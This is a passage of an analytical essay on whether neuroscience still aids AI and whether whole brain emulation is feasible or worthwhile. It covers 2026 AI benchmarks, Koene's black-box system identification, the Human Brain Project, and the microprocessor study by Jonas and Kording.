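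The match has since become less neat. Zador and colleagues note that dopamine signals vary more between cells and brain regions than a single error term would. Gershman's own argument also implies that if neuroscientists get their theories from engineers, they will tend to look in the brain for algorithms engineers already use, and may find approximate matches even where the brain does something else. Convergence is more convincing when the algorithm makes a prediction nobody had thought to test, and when researchers compare it with rival algorithms on the same recordings.

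### AI's record in late 2026

Recent AI results are strong evidence that major advances don't require a copy of the brain. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passes several checking programs. Claude is a language model and does not reproduce the circuits of any brain.

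Models from its makers and their competitors still have trouble with much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly mistakes about position or direction and miscounted objects.

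Requiring all 16 answers in a group to be correct makes small error rates look large, so it matters whether errors are random or repeated. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If those errors were scattered at random, it would get through only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the groups without a mistake. It actually got through 92.4%, because it mostly failed the same few questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model missed every time and half from questions that it missed only sometimes.

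One question in each group also went to four people, who scored 90.8% on average, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of the four got right. Nobody asked the same person 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. People and models differed most clearly in the kinds of question they got wrong. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best at vision and worst at arithmetic, symbol manipulation and reasoning, while the models did worst at vision.

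The gap between human and AI vision is uneven. In *HumanVQA* (2026), at least 85% of participants correctly answered each of 518 questions about images. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of them, and only two questions were missed by nine or more of the models. The gap is closing fast. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the score for 16 correct answers was 30.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 62.4% for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's score rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. All four models came out after late July 2026. AI companies don't publish their full methods, so neuroscience may have contributed, but there is no sign that new findings about the brain drove such quick gains.

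Robots have also improved, though it is harder to say by how much. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple connected general AI models directly to robot arms, without demonstrations or training for the tasks. An arm controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials, while two specialist robot models succeeded in 49 and 30. Nobody had programmed Claude with grasping or pushing skills, but when a book lay too flat to grasp, it pushed the book to the edge of the table and picked it up from there. It was very slow, averaging 280 seconds per successful trial, 211 of which the robot spent waiting for the model to reason. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Apple's system could recover from controller errors that ended the specialists' trials.

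The same model did less well on a broader test. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 182 manipulation tasks, and Opus 5.5 came first with only 47.8%. The models often completed the early steps, then lost hold of an object or stopped before the task was done. The two studies used different tasks and different software to connect the model to the robot, and the results evidently depend heavily on both. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a claim by the robot company Figure that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of jobs such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes that were new to them. A version without the company's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%, so in this case more data accounted for most of the success rate.

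### Whether the weaknesses match the gaps that NeuroAI researchers name

Zador and colleagues expect neuroscience to help AI with physical action, brittle learning, and heavy use of energy and data. On physical action, they write that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the slow tabletop robot trials are consistent with that. But they think bigger models alone are unlikely to close this gap. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 4.5 and Apple's software stayed the same, success on 120 simulated tasks rose from 35.2% to 82.8%. Whatever Anthropic changed between the two versions, replacing one general model with another closed most of the gap on that test.

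Kelly and colleagues measured inconsistency as slips on the same question or a close variant, which differs somewhat from the brittleness that NeuroAI researchers have in mind. Zador and colleagues are more concerned that models mostly stop learning after training. They dismiss external documents and longer inputs as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning".

Apple's team tried a workaround of this kind, letting the model write notes to itself between attempts while its weights stayed fixed. Practice raised its success on two-armed tasks from 26.4% to 84.1%. In a separate experiment, it attempted 42 tasks once each, in sequence, and reached 57.6% without losing its gains on earlier tasks. Brains presumably learn quite differently, but the notes gave the robot much of the benefit of continual learning.

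The match is best on energy, although none of these tests measured it. Gershman himself thinks biology can guide AI here, since chips that imitate the brain's sparse, noisy signalling use much less power. When Harvard founded an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested that it limit the power used for computing to that of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the institute did not adopt the suggestion.

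### How much of the coupling argument survives

Supporters of NeuroAI can fairly reply that loose inspiration still had real effects. Fukushima started from Hubel and Wiesel's work, and Rosenblatt from earlier models of the neuron, though both left out most of the biology. Gershman's complaint that "inspiration" is an empty word is weaker when historians can name what engineers took, such as local detectors, layers, and learning by changing the strength of connections. Gershman accepts that studies of vision inspired convolutional networks and that studies of animal learning inspired temporal-difference learning.

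Nobody can test whether engineers would have developed neural networks without McCulloch and Pitts. The neuroscience findings that most clearly influenced AI date from the 1940s to the 1960s, so they are weak evidence of whether a new connectome or recording method will help AI developers now.

The strong version of the coupling argument, that AI cannot reach the full range of human abilities without new knowledge of the brain, therefore has little support. It hasn't been refuted, because no AI has that range yet, most obviously in physical skill. Zador and colleagues present their programme partly as insurance that would supply new designs if current methods stop improving, "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen". That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but it doesn't show that AI will need the results.

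Neuroscience sped up AI in the field's early decades. There is little evidence that it still does, and energy efficiency is the most promising exception. The claim that neuroscience can help confirm good algorithms holds up best, but neuroscientists often borrow the algorithms they look for. Such confirmation gives little reason to emulate a brain, since the dopamine match needed only recordings from some of an animal's neurons and a theory to compare them with.

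Gershman's argument applies to people who want to extract principles from the brain and build something new with them. It doesn't rule out making a working machine by copying a brain that nobody understands.

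## The case for copying the brain before it is understood

Supporters of brain emulation hope to get an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence. They argue that if engineers know what each part of a brain does and how the parts connect, software that reproduces the parts will also reproduce the intelligence, even if nobody can say where it comes from.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short version of the argument:

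1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, the result will be AI of at least human level.

He concludes that such AI will arrive within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents this. When he wrote, he thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. Emulation was attractive partly because it doesn't require finding them. Engineers have since found algorithms that match or beat people at a good deal of intellectual work, so emulation matters less now as a way of getting AI at all, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

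### What the argument assumes

Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. Sandberg and Bostrom list six assumptions behind it:

- Computability: a computer can calculate the brain's activity, or whatever it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour.
- Non-organicism: builders need to understand the brain's components and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole.
- Scale separation: at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a complete description of the parts is enough to reproduce what happens at larger scales.
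- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that people could actually build can run the model.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some of the body, but not the whole body.

If all six hold and someone can collect the necessary data, people can build a machine that behaves like a human brain without first working out how intelligence arises.

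All six are empirical, though computability is close to being philosophical. It draws on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can compute anything that a physical process computes. No experiment could prove this for every physical process, but neuroscientists could in principle discover that neurons rely on an exception. The assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom call philosophical are physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, and multiple realizability, the view that different materials can produce the same mental state. These matter much more to whether a copy would have a mind than to whether it could do a person's job. Chalmers avoids them by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

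A few scientists deny that the brain's workings are computable. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that engineers could build devices that exploit the same processes. His conclusion that human-level AI is possible would then still hold, but a brain could not be run as software on an ordinary computer.

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis objects that the most important features of consciousness result from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells". In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) raised this objection with Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. Koene answered that billions of model components could interact in the same way, and that brains do a lot to make themselves predictable, for instance by having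 groups of neurons carry the same signal. Koene's position is more convincing, because computers simulate nonlinear systems such as the weather every day, and unpredictability only limits how long a forecast stays accurate.

Scale separation is a more serious matter. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, because the atoms' activity happens on a much smaller scale than the light's. They can't do this with a turbulent fluid, because its scales don't separate. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no level at which the scales separate. The evidence on whether it has one is still incomplete.

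Three of the assumptions also have to hold at the same level of detail. No foreseeable computer could run a model of every atom in the brain, and nobody understands brain regions well enough to model them as single components. The argument needs a level in between that leaves out nothing important, that scientists understand, and that a real computer can simulate.

### How much understanding a copy needs

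Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way, and they think a copy needs only the first kind of knowledge. Suppose synchronised waves of activity help the brain bind concepts together, and these waves arise from the properties of individual neurons and their connections. An accurate model of the neurons and connections will then produce the waves, even if its builders know nothing about binding.

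They concede, however, that nobody can emulate a brain "without some functional understanding". Builders need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some knowledge of the brain's larger-scale activity to tell whether the model is working. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the builders of a successful emulation to understand many kinds of low-level processes broadly but to fall far short of understanding the whole brain.

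This concedes part of Gershman's point that brain data are of little use without a theory. But the theories a copyist needs are about parts such as synapses, ion channels and cell types, which experimenters can study a few at a time. A copyist doesn't need the theory NeuroAI researchers are looking for, of how the whole brain produces intelligent behaviour. The copyist's position is weakest where the two kinds of theory overlap. For example, it is hard to know whether the model can leave out a chemical signal if nobody knows what that signal does for the brain as a whole.

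### Treating neurons as black boxes

A scan shows a neuron's shape and connections, but builders also need to know how it responds to its inputs. Koene told Muehlhauser that the 2008 report focuses almost entirely on collecting structural data and does not explicitly address this problem. His own proposal relies on system identification, the engineering practice of inferring a model of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs.

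Koene (2012), in *Toward Tractable AGI*, presents copying the brain before it is understood as a practical route to artificial general intelligence. He argues that some mathematically elegant designs may be sound in theory but far too slow to use, whereas the brain is full of shortcuts that suit the real world. To capture these shortcuts, researchers would treat a piece of the brain as a black box. They would choose which signals to measure, record the input and output, and look for the transfer function, the rule by which the box updates its state and produces its output.

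Koene treats accurate prediction of spikes as a first approximation to a good emulation, because the eyes and ears send spikes to the brain, the brain controls muscles with spikes, and the relative timing of spikes affects how synapses change during learning. He says researchers must test whether other signals, such as those of non-neuronal cells, also matter.

One general way to write a transfer function is the Volterra series. For a box with a single input x and output y, measured at regular time steps, it is

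y(t) = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i) x(t−i) + Σᵢ Σⱼ h₂(i, j) x(t−i) x(t−j) + …

The constant h₀ is the output when there is no input. Each number h₁(i) is the effect that an input i steps ago has on its own, and each h₂(i, j) is the extra effect of a pair of inputs i and j steps ago. Suppose one spike raises a neuron's output by 1 unit, but two spikes five milliseconds apart raise it by 3. The h₁ terms account for 2 units, and the h₂ term for that pair adds the third. Later terms cover groups of three or more inputs.

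The formula is flexible, but it has a great many coefficients to fit. Let L be the memory, the number of past time steps that still affect the output, and P the order, the size of the largest group of inputs in the formula. Counting each group once, whatever order its members come in, Kekatos and Giannakis (2011), in *Sparse Volterra and Polynomial Regression Models*, give the number of coefficients as

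M = (L + P)! / (L! P!)

With a memory of 10 steps and an order of 2, this is (12 × 11)/2, or 66. With one measurement per millisecond, the number grows as follows.

| Memory | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 11 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 100 milliseconds | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4.6 million |
| 1 second | 1,001 | 501,501 | 168 million | 42 billion |

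Without further assumptions, researchers need at least one measurement for every coefficient. At a thousand measurements a second, fitting the one-second model would take at least 8 minutes of recording at order 2, 47 hours at order 3 and 16 months at order 4. Noise would lengthen all three recordings. According to *Coarse-Grained Nonlinear System Identification* (2020), most applications stop at order 2 because of this growth.

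### Why Koene splits the brain

Modeling a whole brain as a single box is hopeless because people act on things that happened years ago, so the model's memory would have to span years. Even a single input, sampled every millisecond with a memory of one day, would need 3.7 quadrillion coefficients at order 2. Koene calls the single-box approach entirely unfeasible and proposes dividing the brain into many small boxes. The connectome would show which boxes send signals to which, and researchers would fit each box separately.

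Knowing a circuit's wiring can greatly reduce the recording needed to model it. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 neurons, and each neuron's output depends on the last 100 milliseconds of activity. A researcher who doesn't know the wiring has to allow every neuron to affect every other, so the formula for one neuron includes 100,000 past values, one per neuron per millisecond. At order 2, the formula has about 5 billion coefficients, and fitting them takes at least 58 days of recording. If a connectome shows that only ten neurons connect to this one, the formula needs only 1,000 past values and 501,501 coefficients, and the minimum recording time falls to a little over 8 minutes. At order 3, it falls from more than 5,000 years to 47 hours.

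If each of N neurons has only k inputs, knowing the wiring cuts the number of coefficients by a factor of roughly (N/k)ᴾ, so the advantage shrinks as k grows. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives the human average as about 2,000 synapses per neuron. If each came from a different neuron, an order-2 formula with a memory of 100 milliseconds would have 20 billion coefficients and need about 230 days of recording. In that case, boxes the size of a neuron are still too big for a general formula. Koene suggests dividing neurons into electrical compartments, for which biophysicists already have standard equations with far fewer unknowns.

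Theodore Berger's laboratory used the Volterra method to build an experimental memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories. The prosthesis records spikes in one part, CA3, and predicts those in the next part, CA1. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes a version that gives each output neuron its own order-2 formula, random noise, a firing threshold and feedback from its previous spikes. In eight patients with epilepsy, the team's models accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity, according to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*.

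The order-2 terms in that version cover pairs of spikes from the same input but not pairs from different inputs. For ten inputs and a memory of 100 milliseconds, this reduces the number of coefficients from 501,501 to 51,501. Different inputs can still add up to reach the firing threshold, but the formula has no term for dendrites that respond especially strongly when two inputs arrive together. An emulation might need such a term, though a prosthesis may not.

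By the 2008 definitions, the formula fitted for the prosthesis only simulates the inside of a black box. A model assembled from many such boxes could still emulate the brain at the level of the signals between them. Smaller boxes bring the model closer to the brain's own mechanisms and make it less likely that a formula will fit the recordings but fail on unfamiliar input.

### Where the method runs into trouble

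The Volterra series is not designed for systems that learn, as brains do. *Volterra Kernel Identification using Regularized Orthonormal Basis Functions* (2018) states that the series works well when a system follows the same rule at all times and the influence of past inputs fades. Learning changes the rule, and lasting memories preserve the influence of past inputs. A model of the brain therefore needs separate rules for how synapses change, and Koene admits that most of the mechanisms involved are invisible in a scan of dead tissue. Longer recordings don't solve the problem, because the brain changes more the longer researchers record it.

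The recordings also have to be about as fine-grained as the boxes. If researchers can measure only the combined activity of many boxes, different settings of the individual boxes may explain the measurements equally well. Koene distinguishes a black box, which researchers can only observe, from a gray box, which they can also stimulate. Stimulation helps because it produces combinations of inputs that might never occur naturally.

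He suggests testing the whole procedure on something small first. Researchers could grow virtual brain tissue in a computer, hide its settings and test whether their methods can recover those settings. They could then divide a piece of real tissue, perhaps from a retina, into small boxes, fit a model to each box and check whether the models together behave like the original tissue.

Work on the first kind of test has begun. *A spatially discretized convolutional neural mass model for studying meso-scale spatio-temporal transformations* divides the CA3 region of a rat's hippocampus into patches of 500 by 200 micrometres and fits a set of Volterra formulas to each, with links that follow the known anatomy. The training data came from a detailed computer simulation, so the study is a useful test of the method but not evidence that it would work on a real brain.

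### Full detail in small animals first

Carboncopies' *Inverse Problem*, a web page from the foundation that Koene started, now describes system identification mostly as a way to turn connectomes into working models, because the most promising methods for getting detailed data from a whole brain produce maps of its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues also build their strategy around the fact that a brain's structure is easier to capture than its activity. Researchers can slice and scan a preserved brain for as long as it takes, but they must record from a living one quickly and without damaging it.

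Their plan is for researchers to record a living animal's brain activity, map the same brain after death, and build a model from both. They set the model's parameters with some of the recordings and hold back the rest to test it. They then compare the model's activity and behaviour with the animal's, and use the errors to decide what to measure next.

Recording the brain is not enough, because different circuits can produce the same activity. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together just before neuron C. Either could be driving C, and more recording of the same kind won't show which. Researchers can find out by activating A alone. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want many experiments with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

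They recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data, as completely as possible, from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, and find out which details a faithful model needs. At the same time, engineers would develop cheaper ways to map mammalian brains, as well as computers suited to running models of them.

Emulating a small enough brain is a sensible way to avoid choosing the details in advance, because researchers can try to include nearly everything. It would also test scale separation and component tractability directly. But even small brains are hard to record. When the report came out, the best single-neuron recordings covered about 80% of the larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. Schons puts the figure for the fly at about 1%.

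Schons, who led the report, proposes recording and mapping the brains of at least 50 animals of one small-brained species. Modellers could then hide part of the recordings, try to predict the hidden activity from the rest, and measure how quickly accuracy falls as they hide more. This would show whether partial recordings might be enough for a mouse, whose whole brain nobody expects to record soon.

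The plan for larger brains is to train a program to predict neurons' behavior from their structure. Schons compares it to speech recognition, in which software learns from recordings paired with transcripts and can then transcribe new speech. The brain program would learn from brain activity paired with detailed maps of the same tissue. Schons calls the idea speculative and says it might fail entirely.

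The strategy also assumes that the details that matter in small animals are roughly those that matter in large ones. Koene doubts this holds for the worm. Its neurons mostly don't spike, and each does a sophisticated job of its own, so he compares them to 302 different brain regions. He considers the fly a much better stand-in for mammals. If he is right, researchers would learn a good deal about method from a perfect worm emulation, but little about which details a human emulation needs.

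### What AI is supposed to gain

The largest promised benefit is a working general intelligence that nobody had to design. This requires all six of Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions to hold for the human brain, and enough data to set the model's parameters. It also requires Chalmers's third premise, that a machine which reproduces a person's behaviour counts as AI. Smaller emulations would be steps towards this benefit but would not deliver any of it.

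Researchers could also use an emulation to look for the brain's principles. They could stop it, restart it from the same state, change one synapse and measure every neuron, none of which is possible with an animal. But the emulation must respond correctly to changes that nobody has tried on a real brain, or the experiments will show only how the emulation works. Researchers must also be able to extract a principle from the results, and complete access to the internals of language models has not made them easy to understand. A fly emulation might be enough, though, if the principles apply beyond flies.

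Partial results could also be useful. Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to help engineers build brain-inspired hardware for pattern recognition and AI. Schons hopes to search animal brains for algorithms, much as drug developers search plants and animals for useful molecules, and points out that a fruit fly uses about as much energy in its whole life as a modern AI chip uses in a tenth of a second. This benefit depends on the mechanism still working and being useful once engineers move it from a brain to a chip, but not on completing an emulation or on all six assumptions. The brain's energy efficiency may not carry over to chips. A human-scale model of 86 billion simplified neurons needed 14,012 graphics processors and still ran about 120 times slower than a brain.

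Finally, Zanichelli and colleagues write that some supporters expect AI systems with an architecture like the brain's to be easier to align with human values. This assumes that human values depend heavily on the brain's architecture. They can't depend on it entirely, because people with very similar brains hold very different values. A faithful emulation of a particular adult would have whatever values that person had learned, good or bad, while an AI system that borrowed only the brain's general layout would still have to get its values from training.

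## The case that emulation is the wrong goal

Some neuroscientists think brain emulation would be a poor goal even if it were possible. They argue that building an emulation would require most of the knowledge it is supposed to provide, and that a perfect copy might be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Others add that AI needs general principles more than biological detail. These objections became prominent during a long dispute over two projects that the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in Europe.

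### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram, known for his experiments on synapses, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, which used an IBM supercomputer to model a small piece of rat cortex. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and that a hologram would then talk to the audience. Ed Yong marked the tenth anniversary of the talk in The Atlantic with *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019).

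In January 2013 the European Union chose Markram's much larger Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes and promised it about €1 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a secret jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, made the choice, and officials hoped the flagships would help European industry catch up in computing. The stated aim in the original proposal was "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

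Within a year, Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee had cut much of its research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories had left. In July 2014 critics sent the European Commission an open letter attacking the project's science and management. The letter gathered about 800 signatures. A committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute and, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point. In 2015 the project's board dissolved the executive committee, and the project restored the research on cognition and shifted its focus towards data and software tools.

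That year Blue Brain published its best-known result, a reconstruction of a column of cortex from a two-week-old rat. The column was about 2 millimetres deep and less than half a millimetre across. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* reports that it contained 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 37 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has about 2,200 times as many neurons.

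Nobody had mapped the wiring of this piece of cortex, so an algorithm generated it. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* explains that the algorithm found places where the model's axons and dendrites came close together, then selected among them to match biological measurements, such as the usual number of synapses per connection. The team produced several versions of the wiring this way. The model therefore represented a typical piece of rat cortex rather than copying any particular rat's.

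The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. It received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The project did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared platform of data and modelling tools called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that surgeons were testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients.

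An expert panel that reviewed the project for the European Commission was more favourable. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praised the atlas, the multi-scale simulations and two computing systems with brain-like hardware. But they found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with little direct impact on the applications foreseen in the proposal.

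The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. Its *Press Resources* gives final totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled, about the size of a mouse brain. But its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says that the tissue models capture average information and are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". The project considered its mission complete because it had developed the main algorithms for building such models, which was much less than Markram had promised in 2009.

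This history is weak evidence against emulation itself, because the managers made mistakes that had little to do with the science, the Human Brain Project largely gave up its original aim after two years, and Blue Brain's cortex model had no measured connectome. The history is better evidence that a project needs a test it can fail. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies connectomes, argued in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, that Blue Brain's potentially fatal flaw was having no clear criterion of success. In Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, Noah Hutton, who spent ten years filming the project, recalls that he had no answer when Seung later asked him how anyone would have known if the simulated activity was wrong.

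### Whether a faithful model needs the knowledge it should supply

Markram told his critics that he wanted the simulation to be a test bed where scientists could try out hypotheses without experimenting on animals, and that he had never meant it to be an artificial intelligence. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who was writing a book about brain models, told Yong that such a test bed would be incredibly valuable, but that the reasoning was circular because scientists would already need very advanced ideas about the brain to build the simulation in which they hoped to test their ideas. She thought such a simulation should be possible "once neuroscience is 'finished'", but found it hard to see as a step toward that point.

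Her objection is strongest when applied to a particular prediction. Suppose a brain model predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Some parts of the model come from measurements and others from its builders' assumptions. The prediction may be both new and reliable if it depends only on the measured parts, but if it depends on an assumption, it shows only what that assumption implies, and someone still has to do the experiment. In the 2015 rat model, for instance, any effect that depended on the exact wiring might have come from the algorithm that placed the synapses.

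Scientists from the Human Brain Project replied with a comparison to weather forecasting. Forecasters know the small-scale physics and chemistry of the air and use computers to calculate what happens across the globe. They don't need to understand a storm before they simulate it. Builders of a brain model could likewise start with knowledge of neurons and synapses and learn something new about circuits.

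Adrienne Fairhall of the University of Washington rejected the comparison with planets and weather. She told Yong that, unlike them, "a brain is built to be about other things", because it takes in information about the world and moves a body. A simulated brain without eyes or limbs would leave out what the brain's activity is for. This is a good reason to give the model senses and a body, but it doesn't show that copying is pointless.

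A more serious weakness of the comparison is that meteorologists have good equations for air and can check their forecasts every day, while neuroscientists have good equations for only some parts of some neurons and few opportunities to check a model of a whole brain.

The objection therefore matters less when more of a model rests on measurement. It was strong against simulating a human brain in 2009, when most of the necessary data did not exist. It is weaker for the fruit fly, now that researchers have measured the wiring of a whole fly brain. They still have to estimate many other properties, and they may not know which biological mechanisms they have left out.

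### A microprocessor as a test case

Even a model with no guesswork might not explain anything. Lindsay pointed out that scientists already had a brain in a skull and would now have one in a computer, and asked, "What does that tell you?" Jonas and Kording (2017) came closest to an experiment on this question in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers understand completely.

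The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the 6502's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the circuits to make a complete wiring map of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The team then wrote a program that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulated chip can run the original Atari games.

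Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each and counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. They compared their findings with the chip's known design. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for instance) and stores the result. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should reveal at least part of this hierarchy.

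In one experiment modeled on studies of brain damage, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Those 186 perform simple steps, such as part of an addition, that only one game happened to need while starting up. An investigator who didn't know the design might mistake one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

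Their other methods also found real patterns that explained little.

| Method | Finding | What the known design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | The chip has one physical type of transistor, used in different ways |
| Compare each transistor's activity with screen brightness | Some respond strongly to particular brightness levels | The five examples they present have no direct role in setting brightness |
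| Compare the spikes of 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another | Some true influences between regions | The method also missed a real influence and found a false one |
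| Reduce all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

An earlier version of the idea appears in a well-known joke about biologists who try to understand a radio by removing parts from a hundred radios and listening to the noises. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells it and adds that an engineer would draw the radio's circuit diagram, which is enough both to understand the radio and to reproduce it. The microprocessor shows that being able to reproduce a device does not guarantee understanding it. Its circuit diagram was enough to reproduce the chip, but Jonas and Kording's methods did not reveal how the chip works from either the diagram or the working copy.

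The study succeeded as a test of copying. A team built an exact working copy from a wiring map, and the copy ran games it had not been designed around. But the task was far easier than copying a brain, because every transistor follows the same known rule without random variation. The team also relied on its knowledge of electronics. Its images did not show a further 1,018 transistors of another kind, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit. Someone with no theory of how such chips work could not have done this, which is a small example of the circularity Lindsay described.

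Critics of the Human Brain Project said that copying a brain in detail would reveal nothing about thought, just as copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its software. In the study, the games were separate files that the researchers loaded into the simulated console. A brain, however, stores much of what it has learned in its synapses, so a sufficiently complete copy would include its "software". The copy would run, though it might still be hard to explain.

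The evidence for opacity is strong for the methods Jonas and Kording tried but weaker for methods in general. They studied only the start of three games and never ran a simpler program on the chip. They suggest lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled exactly which instruction the chip was running. They also say better theories would have helped, since anyone who knew the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

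### Principles or realism

Matteo Colombo, a philosopher at Tilburg University, makes a related argument about AI in *Why build a virtual brain?* (2016). He discusses computers that imitate the brain to handle uncertain and ambiguous data. He argues that these computers are limited mainly because engineers lack general principles for combining learning, reasoning and the formation of concepts in one flexible system, not because the computers lack biological realism.

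One of his examples is a 2012 simulation by IBM researchers with 65 billion simple neurons and 16 trillion synapses, in a pattern that imitated the wiring of a macaque's brain. Let N be the number of neurons, S the average number of synapses per neuron and H the average number of spikes per neuron per second. To simulate one second of activity, the computer must process

N × S × H

spike transmissions. Here N × S is 16 trillion and H was 8.1, so the total is about 130 trillion. The supercomputer took 388 seconds to do this. The engineers learned a good deal about how well their machine coped with so much communication, but nothing new about how a macaque thinks.

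Markram had criticised IBM's earlier simulations because their simple neurons were "missing 99.999% of the brain". Colombo replies that there is no single standard of realism, because the details a model needs depend on what its builders want to find out, and the IBM team wanted to find out about computers. This is a fair defence of IBM's model, but an emulation, by definition, must meet a standard of realism.

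Colombo contrasts such projects with Spaun, a model by Chris Eliasmith and colleagues that has only 2.5 million neurons. IBM's simulation had 26,000 times as many. Spaun can perceive, move, learn from rewards and solve simple reasoning problems. Its designers started from a principle they called semantic pointers, which are compressed patterns of activity that stand for larger ones, much as a small image file stands for a full-sized picture. Anne Churchland, then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Yong that her team could use hundreds of thousands of neurons to model how brains combine sight and sound, and that she didn't see what 70 billion would add.

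The contrast shows that a large number of neurons doesn't produce intelligent behaviour by itself, but it can't show what a faithful copy of a brain would do, because IBM's model wasn't a faithful copy. Later AI is better evidence for Colombo's main claim, since language models have become far more flexible without becoming more like the brain. His choice of principles has held up less well. He expected the most from semantic pointers and from theories in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its errors. Language models do learn by predicting text, but engineers built them without semantic pointers or a unified theory of the brain.

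Colombo's objection is most damaging to projects that add biological detail without producing a working copy of a brain, as every large project so far has done. It doesn't rule out copying a whole human brain without knowing the principles by which it works.

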